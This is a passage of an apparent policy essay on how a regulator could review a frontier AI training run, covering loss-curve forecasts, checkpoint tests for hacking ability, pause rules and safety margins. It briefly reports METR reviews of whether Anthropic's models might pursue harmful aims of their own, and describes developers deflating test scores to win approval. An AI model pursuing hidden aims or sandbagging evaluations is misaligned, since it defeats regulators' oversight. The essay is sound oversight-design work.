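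*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and *Abra* (2026) reports it in image generators. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the curves coincide only if the models have the same number of tokens per parameter, the same schedule, and an optimiser that averages its adjustments over the same share of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models don't meet these conditions, and their curves don't coincide. The hypothetical developer's small models are useful here only if it trained them to meet these conditions.

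When a curve departs from the shared shape, something in the run has probably changed. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' runs, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the trouble had begun at about 60%, when the team restarted the job on different machines. The cause was a numerical fault in the software. The same comparison might reveal an undeclared change to the training recipe. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, an incorrectly scaled learning rate disturbed the shape even among small models whose final losses were almost unaffected.

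The final loss is unknown during the run, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the loss curve from 25% to 50% of training with the smallest model's curve. That value is also a forecast of the final loss. If the hypothetical model's corrected loss is 1.859 at the halfway point, its reducible part is 0.042. Dividing this by 1.12 gives 0.038, and adding back the irreducible 1.817 gives a final loss of 1.855. The filing's law predicts that loss for twice the planned compute.

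The reviewer must check this estimate as well as the curve's shape. If a better recipe lowered the reducible loss by the same proportion throughout the run, the rescaled curve would still have the expected shape even though the model was far ahead of its forecast. Early estimates are less reliable. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) concludes that the final loss is generally predictable from about a third of the way through training. The first two milestones therefore mainly show whether the run has started as planned.

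### Predicting the final score from early ones

Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's later test scores from the first 20% of its run (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026). They used 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network's inputs are the scores so far and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to a long sample of text. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves based on loss, even though those curves used the true future loss. The network's 10–90% intervals, which should contain 80% of outcomes, contained 77.6%. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning on past scores, so a regulator could get most of the benefit without collecting the probabilities.

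Patel and colleagues applied their measure of how well a model predicts expert solutions to a run in progress. They used the first 80,000 steps of a public 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast its scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. Their forecasts were off by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.1 to 6.9 points on individual tests. The average error was 5.9 points for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute.

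Neither team tested its method at frontier scale. Hu and colleagues' largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the planned model has about 170 times as many. Both teams forecast scores on tests where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, which is very different from carrying out a long attack. The reviewer could try both methods on checkpoints of the developer's previous model, but should treat their forecasts as a second opinion.

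The quality of the logs limits every method of this kind. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and 8 other forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier curves of reinforcement learning. On runs with sparse logs, all the methods lost most of their skill, and none could reliably predict which runs would fail. Showing the language models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. The regulator should therefore require frequent measurements from the main run and complete logs from the developer's earlier runs.

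### Testing a checkpoint for dangerous abilities

Testing a checkpoint directly requires less guesswork, but a high learning rate also lowers its score. The developer can correct this by training a copy a little further with a falling rate, but that takes a lot of compute. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that a few such side runs could have used 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pre-training compute.

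Its developers instead averaged the parameters of recent checkpoints, a technique called merging. While the learning rate was constant, the merged models' average score on 12 tests was 2 to 4 points higher than that of single checkpoints. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged checkpoints from constant-rate training matched a model trained with a falling rate. Merging also makes scores less erratic, and *MaP* (2025) reports that merging four to eight checkpoints was enough for a large improvement.

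Merging can't show the effect of training that hasn't happened yet. The Nemotron developers switched to higher-quality text after 80% of the tokens, so a test at 75% would have missed the effect of the switch. If the hypothetical plan includes a similar switch, the developer should add a milestone after it or briefly train a copy of an earlier checkpoint on the later text.

The merged checkpoint then needs a short, fixed course of post-training, like the one Singhal and colleagues gave their candidates. If the developer gives it a tenth of the planned reinforcement learning, this takes 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a day on the full cluster. The course includes practice at hacking and trains the model not to refuse. The reviewer sets its contents in advance so the developer can't lower the score by training the checkpoint badly.

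The regulator's testers then run the 1,000 tasks under the conditions stated in the filing, with 2.5 million tokens and one submission per task. They also rerun a sample of the tasks with 25 million tokens, in case the new model benefits more from a large token budget than the previous one did. The test environment has to be secure enough to contain a model much more capable than forecast. Afterwards the developer deletes the tested copy, because it is a hacking model without safeguards. A low score is reassuring only about that checkpoint, since an ability may still appear suddenly later in the run.

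### Explain, file again or pause

The approval should state what follows from each kind of miss.

| Response | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | A score is outside its tolerance, or the loss curve departs from the expected shape | Gives the reviewer the logs and a cause within five working days, and continues training |
| File again | The results imply at least twice the planned effective compute, a checkpoint scores above 40%, or the recipe changes | Submits a new forecast, and trains no further than the next milestone until the reviewer accepts it |
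| Pause | The headroom falls below the safety margin set in the approval, or the developer withholds a log or checkpoint | Stops training and restricts access to the checkpoints |

Suppose the halfway checkpoint scores 34% instead of 27%, and the estimated final loss is 1.855. Both results imply twice the planned effective compute. If that ratio holds to the end, the forecast score rises from 40% to 47% and the headroom halves from 6.7 to about 3.4. The developer must file again, and must also pause if the approval required more headroom than that.

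The reviewer had made allowances for undercounted compute, uncertainty in the scaling law and new training methods. The halfway result measures the combined effect of all three so far, so the reviewer replaces those allowances with that result and a margin for its error. The allowance for later training, larger token budgets and better tools still applies in full.

The developer should also explain a result worse than forecast, because repairing the problem may change what the model can do. Marin's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model describes how the loss became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps and how the team fixed it with a change during the run. Under the rules above, such a change would require a new filing. To avoid long delays, the developer can list likely repairs in the original filing, such as rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, and estimate how each would affect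 the forecast.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Each milestone is another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose random variation in the tasks and the short post-training run produces normally distributed errors in the scores, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the tolerance is 3.3 points above the expected score, a run exactly on plan has a 5% chance of exceeding it at any one milestone. Over four independent milestones, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%.

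Raising the tolerance to 4.5 points keeps the total chance to about 5%, even if the results are related. The test would still detect a doubling of effective compute about four times in five at the halfway point, but only about half the time at the 10% milestone, where the difference in scores is smaller. A reviewer who checks the loss every day needs even wider limits.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a request for an explanation. But before ordering a pause because of a test score, the reviewer should have the developer repeat the short post-training run, and should then test the new copy on fresh tasks.

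### Confidentiality and the cost of a pause

The milestones are as commercially sensitive as the rest of the filing. The developer can give them to the regulator in confidence and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. If it later releases the file, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the milestones haven't changed. The checkpoints can stay in the developer's data centre, on isolated machines that the testers control during the test. The testers should keep the tasks and the held-out text secret and report only overall results, because a developer that saw the tasks or text could train the model on them.

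The developer can resume from a checkpoint after a pause without losing work, but it must still pay for the chips while training is stopped. At $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so a two-week pause would cost about $67 million. The developer's contract includes 43 days beyond those needed for installation and training, so the pause might not require an extension. During the pause, the developer could use the chips for the repeat test or for work on other approved models.

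Delaying the product may cost more, especially if competitors keep training. To limit that cost, the regulator should commit to a deadline, such as 14 days, for deciding whether to let the run continue, shorten it or end it. Training shouldn't restart automatically if the regulator misses the deadline, because a developer could then gain permission by supplying evidence too slowly. The pause also has to cover the checkpoints. Otherwise the developer could stop pre-training but still give the halfway model its full post-training and use it inside the company.

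## How much safety margin to require

The reviewer now has three allowances for how far the planned model's effective compute might exceed the plan: a factor of 1.3 for undercounted compute, 2 for new training methods, and 3 for later training, larger token budgets and better tools. To decide on the application, the reviewer combines them into one safety margin and compares it with the headroom of 6.7, the factor by which effective compute would have to exceed the plan for the predicted score to reach the 60% threshold.

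### Three ways to combine the allowances

The same three allowances can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how the reviewer combines them.

| Treatment of the allowances | Safety margin | Decision with a headroom of 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three | 7.8 | Refuse |
| Treat all three as independent random errors | 3.8 | Approve |
| Apply the factor of 3 in full and treat the other two as random | 6.3 | Approve narrowly |

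Multiplying the three allowances (1.3 × 2 × 3) assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If each true factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its allowance, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is only 1 in 8,000.

The usual way to combine independent random errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Because these errors multiply, the reviewer does this with their logarithms:

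margin = exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.8

This is much lower than 7.8 because an error in one direction will often be offset by an error in the other.

The calculation shouldn't treat the factor of 3 as a random error, because that factor only ever raises the forecast and so can't offset an error elsewhere. The reviewer should combine only 1.3 and 2 as random errors, which gives 2.1, and then multiply by the full 3, which gives 6.3.

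Even that is generous to the developer. A random error centred on no change implies that the new recipe might be worse than the old one, but the paired ladders put the gain from new methods at between 1.4 and 2. The reviewer could instead apply a gain of 1.7 in full, roughly the middle of that range, and treat only the remaining uncertainty as random. The margin would then be about 6.9, just above the headroom.

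The errors may also not be independent. If a developer understates its compute because it wants approval, it may understate its new methods for the same reason. A better design might also make reinforcement learning work better, in which case the allowances for both would be too small. The reviewer should therefore treat errors as independent only when they have clearly separate causes, such as chance in the choice of test tasks and a miscount of chip-hours.

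### What an uncertain slope does

All three decisions in the table treat the slope of the developer's logistic curve as exact. That slope, a rise of 0.98 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, comes from only two scores, and the trial model's 34 successes in 1,000 tasks could easily have been 28 or 40 by chance.

| Tasks the trial model solved | Slope | Forecast for the planned model | Headroom | Margin with the factor for later training in full |
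|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.08 | 42% | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 34 | 0.98 | 40% | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 38% | 10 | 7.0 |

Six fewer successes would have turned a narrow approval into a clear refusal. The margin also shrinks on a steeper curve, because the reviewer used the curve to convert the previous model's gain from better tools into compute, and the same gain then corresponds to less compute. This partly offsets the effect of the slope, but a slope of 1.01 would still be enough to bring the headroom below the margin.

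The reviewer can also express this as a probability. The model has about a 3.6% chance of reaching the threshold if the slope is exactly 0.98, the factor of 3 applies in full, and the other two errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for random variation in the trial model's score, which makes the slope uncertain, raises the chance to about 6%. If the regulator's limit were 5%, this uncertainty alone would change the decision.

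The headroom depends heavily on the choice of curve. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues used, fitted to the same two scores, puts the threshold at more than 100 times the planned compute, so the developer could reasonably argue that the logistic curve is too pessimistic. But the outside estimate of 50% is well above that formula's forecast of 33%, which gives the reviewer some evidence, in addition to caution, for keeping the logistic curve.

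### Margins in existing rules and policies

No current rule tells the reviewer which number to use. Measure 4.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
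- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate;
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets round them or switches them off.

The hypothetical margin covers the first two but not safeguards, because the filing is a forecast of what the model can do, regardless of any restrictions the developer later places on it.

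Measure 4.2 of the Code also requires developers to act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a model just below the threshold is already a problem. Under Measure 7.3, developers outline how they intend to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. A reviewer could use that outline to check the allowance for later training. But each developer chooses its own margin and justifies it in its report, so one company could choose a much smaller margin than another for the same risk.

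Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used to require a full assessment of a model if its gains on relevant automated tests were at least as large as a fourfold increase in effective compute would produce, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level of capability without surprising advances in widely available methods. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having reached that level.

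The interval between tests also sets a minimum margin. If the next test comes after a fourfold increase, a model that passes today needs at least enough headroom to stay below the threshold until then. On the hypothetical curve, a fourfold increase takes the score from 45% to 60%, so a model scoring above 45% would already be too close. Under the policy, if a model was just below a threshold, a senior official could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. The policy also allowed some headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, though Anthropic called the size of those effects very difficult to estimate.

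Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations, which a model should pass before it reaches a dangerous level. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to repeat them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. On the hypothetical curve, a sixfold increase raises the score from 41% to 60%, so the planned model's forecast of 40% would be only one percentage point below the alert level. Neither company's interval was an estimate of forecasting error, so the reviewer can't adopt fourfold or sixfold as the margin on that basis. The intervals show only that margins of this size would be similar to the intervals developers have set for themselves.

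Anthropic's present practice depends more on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when the company releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead.

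Version 3 also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that this abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For a regulator, this is a reason to write the margin into the approval, because a company can revise its own policy when a margin becomes burdensome.

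### Judging how far a model is from danger

METR's reviews of Anthropic's models show how hard it is to measure the distance to a threshold, even when the model already exists. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). The tasks weren't hard enough to find one, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR instead relied on evidence that the results fitted the existing trend and that the model still sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

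This argument is reasonable, but it gives no factor that a reviewer could compare with 6.7. It also gets weaker as models improve, because testers run out of tasks that the models fail. A developer's own version of the argument can be inadequate. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

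In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered a different danger, that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training the models to behave well. They found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

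The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, the reason for the low estimate matters when setting a margin. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, every gain in capability makes it less safe. A developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute can't cite the previous model's good record as evidence that the next one needs a smaller margin.

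In November, after getting much more extensive access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study of the company's research, METR noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. If experts with this much access can't tell which side of a threshold a finished model is on, a reviewer working from a forecast should assume similar uncertainty around the 60% line.

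### The nuclear standard

Nuclear regulators have a more exact way to set a margin. In the United States, the operator of a water-cooled reactor must show that if the reactor lost its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below about 1,200°C. One accepted way to show this is to calculate the temperature with a realistic computer model, allow for uncertainty, and show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are below the limit. Engineers call this a 95/95 standard.

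Each calculation can take a lot of computing time, so engineers use a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the model many times, each time choosing random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the power of the reactor or the rate at which heat escapes. 95% of all possible results stay below some temperature T. Each run has a 5% chance of exceeding T, so the chance that none of *n* runs exceeds it is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 runs this is 4.8%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the hottest result is above T. If that result is below the legal limit, then T is too, and the design passes. To allow one result above the limit, they would need 93 runs.

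The method works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution, so it doesn't require the bell curves assumed earlier. An AI reviewer could use it the same way, drawing random values for the slope, the compute and the gain from new methods, and calculating a score each time. These calculations take almost no time, so the reviewer could run 100,000 and count how many scores reach 60%.

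Wilks's formula is more useful when each trial is expensive, as in training models. To find out whether an ability sometimes appears suddenly, the developer could train 59 copies of a small model from different random starts. If the ability appeared in none of them, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than 5% of such runs. At 10²³ FLOP each, the copies would together take about 0.6% of the planned run's compute.

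That result would apply only to models of that size and recipe. The formula deals with sampling error, the uncertainty from seeing only some of the possible results. In the reactor calculation, engineers know the main physical processes and have tested the equations in experiments, so most of the important uncertainties are in the inputs. Nobody has comparable equations for how training produces the ability to break into a network. If a new ability appears at 10²⁷ FLOP through a mechanism the logistic curve leaves out, the reviewer could draw a million random slopes without finding it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

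Extra headroom gives some protection against an unknown mechanism, but the reviewer can't calculate how much. The approval therefore also needs milestones and the power to pause.

The 95% figure also suits reactors better than training runs. A reactor may never lose its cooling water, and if it does, there are other barriers between the fuel and the public. An approved training run will almost certainly take place, so a 5% chance of crossing the threshold means one in twenty such runs would cross it. A standard stricter than 95% would require a larger margin.

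| Accepted chance of reaching the threshold | Safety margin |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 |

The table applies the full factor of 3, assumes the other two errors follow bell curves, and treats the slope as exact. The figure for 1 in 1,000 deserves little trust because it depends on the extreme ends of distributions that nobody has measured.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares acceptable risks in AI and aviation. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. The project's illustrative limit for a leading AI company, when AI is taking over AI research, is roughly a 1% chance per month of permanently losing control to AI. The project acknowledges that this is enormously high, but chose it because it thinks a country acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China could do little better.

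Crossing the hypothetical threshold would do much less harm, and might do none if the developer kept the model secure. The acceptable chance of crossing it therefore depends on what happens afterward. A regulator might accept a 1 in 20 chance if the developer already had the security that the stricter rules require, but insist on 1 in 100 if it didn't.

### The cost of too much or too little

On the developer's curve, a model would reach the threshold at about 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing that by the safety margin gives the largest run the reviewer could approve. A margin of 6.3 allows slightly more than the developer asked for. A margin of 7.8 allows 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a forecast score of 38.5% instead of 40%. A margin of 12 allows 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a forecast score of 34%.

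A somewhat wider margin lowers the model's capability only slightly, at least on this test, because scores rise with the logarithm of compute. The commercial effect could be larger, since a small difference in ability may decide which company wins a customer. A wider margin might also mean losing some of the model's help with medicine or with defending networks. A margin of 30 would allow only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, little more than twice the previous model's compute, and the developer might decide that such a run wasn't worth the effort.

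Very wide margins can also make the regulator's job harder. If the regulator refuses a large pre-training run, the developer may use its chips for reinforcement learning or inference instead, where forecasts are less reliable, or move the work to a country without such rules. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a good reason for a company to hesitate before pausing alone. It is a weaker reason for a regulator to avoid wide margins if the same margin applies to every developer in its jurisdiction, though foreign competitors remain a problem.

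If the margin is too narrow, the developer may discover a dangerous capability only after the model has it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, after internal tests showed that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Pausing was the right kind of response, and it doesn't show that anyone's forecast was wrong. But by then OpenAI had to protect a model with that capability, and it had a strong reason to finish developing it. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release.

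Too wide a margin is also easier to correct than too narrow a one. A developer that was wrongly refused can train a larger model the next year, but the regulator can't undo the theft of a dangerous model it wrongly allowed. This supports choosing the wider margin in close cases. The margin still needs a limit, because a regulator that refuses every application will probably lose political support for refusing the dangerous ones.

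### How new evidence changes the margin

If the required margin grew with the uncertainty a developer reported, developers would have a reason to claim more certainty than they had. The regulator can avoid this by publishing large default allowances that the developer can reduce only with evidence from records and experiments. If the developer withholds a log or a checkpoint, the default stays in force.

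The next table starts from a margin of 7.8, with all three allowances in full, and changes one of them at a time.

| What the reviewer learns | Change in the allowance | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives up most of the chip time it had reserved for restarts | Undercounted compute: 1.3 to 1.1 | 6.6 |
| More copies of the paired models support the lower estimate of the gain from new methods | New methods: 2 to 1.4 | 5.5 |
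| A second team gets much better results from the previous model | Later training and tools: 3 to 5 | 13 |

Either of the first two findings would bring the margin below the headroom of 6.7. Giving up spare chip time is probably the easiest way for this developer to get approval. The third finding would rule out the planned run, so a developer might be reluctant to look for better ways of using its own model. The regulator should have its own testers or an outside team do that search.

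Other evidence affects the headroom. If the developer ran the trial model on 4,000 tasks instead of 1,000, chance would cause about half as much error in its score, and the slope would be more certain. A new trial model at 10²⁵ FLOP would help show whether the logistic curve is the right shape. If experts lowered the threshold to 50%, no reasonable margin would allow the full run.

In the hypothetical filing, the developer predicts the score directly from compute, so the margin leaves out the factor of two from the loss audit. If the developer had instead predicted the loss and then the score from it, the margin would be the product of all four allowances, 15.6.

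The forecast matches the outside estimate only with the full allowances for compute and new methods, and all five of the developer's earlier models scored above its central forecasts. This suggests that errors in compute and methods tend to push scores up and don't cancel out, so the reviewer has good reason to multiply all three allowances and require a margin of 7.8. Adding a further penalty for the developer's record, as bank supervisors do with their multipliers, would partly count the same errors twice. If the next few results fell evenly on both sides of the forecasts, the reviewer could treat the errors in compute and methods as random again and reduce the margin to 6.3.

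### Approve, cap or refuse

The reviewer has three decisions to choose from.

| Decision | When it fits | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The headroom exceeds the margin for the whole run, even with a plausibly steeper slope | Complete the run, subject to the registered milestones |
| Approve up to a compute cap | A smaller run has enough headroom, but the full run doesn't or is too close to call | Train to the cap, then wait for a further review |
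| Refuse | Even a much smaller run lacks headroom, or the filing has no usable forecast for the dangerous ability | File again with better evidence, or apply under the stricter rules for models above the threshold |

A regulator that refuses an application because the developer has no usable forecast is following the same principle as Anthropic's 2025 policy, which treated a model as dangerous if the company couldn't show that it wasn't. Even if nobody can make a good forecast, a developer can still proceed by applying under the stricter rules, provided it can protect and contain a model above the threshold.

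The reviewer can approve only part of the hypothetical run, because the margin of 7.8 exceeds the headroom of 6.7. On the central slope, the cap could be as high as 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trial model's true score is 2.8% instead of 3.4%, the curve is steeper and that maximum falls to about 6.5 × 10²⁶. The reviewer sets the cap at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves some room for error and matches the halfway milestone, where the developer already has to test a checkpoint.

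A cap is useful only if the developer can stop there. The developer should plan a learning-rate schedule that keeps the rate constant up to the cap, so it can then either continue training or lower the rate and finish a smaller model. Its contract for chips should allow for either outcome. AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need explicit plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules to make sure people follow those plans. The reviewer can ask to see the plans before training starts.

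At the cap, the checkpoint's results replace the allowances for undercounted compute and new methods. The remaining factor of 3 is multiplied by about 1.5, to allow for random error in the checkpoint's score, which gives a new margin of 4.5. If the checkpoint scores 27%, as planned, and its loss is consistent with that score, the headroom for the full run is still 6.7. This exceeds the margin, so the reviewer can approve the second half of the run.

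If the checkpoint scores 34%, which implies twice the planned effective compute, the headroom for the full run is only about 3.4, and the reviewer refuses to approve the second half of the run. The developer can still finish the model at its present size. That model's forecast score is about 40% and its headroom is 6.7, because it has already reached the effective compute that the developer's filing gave for the whole run.
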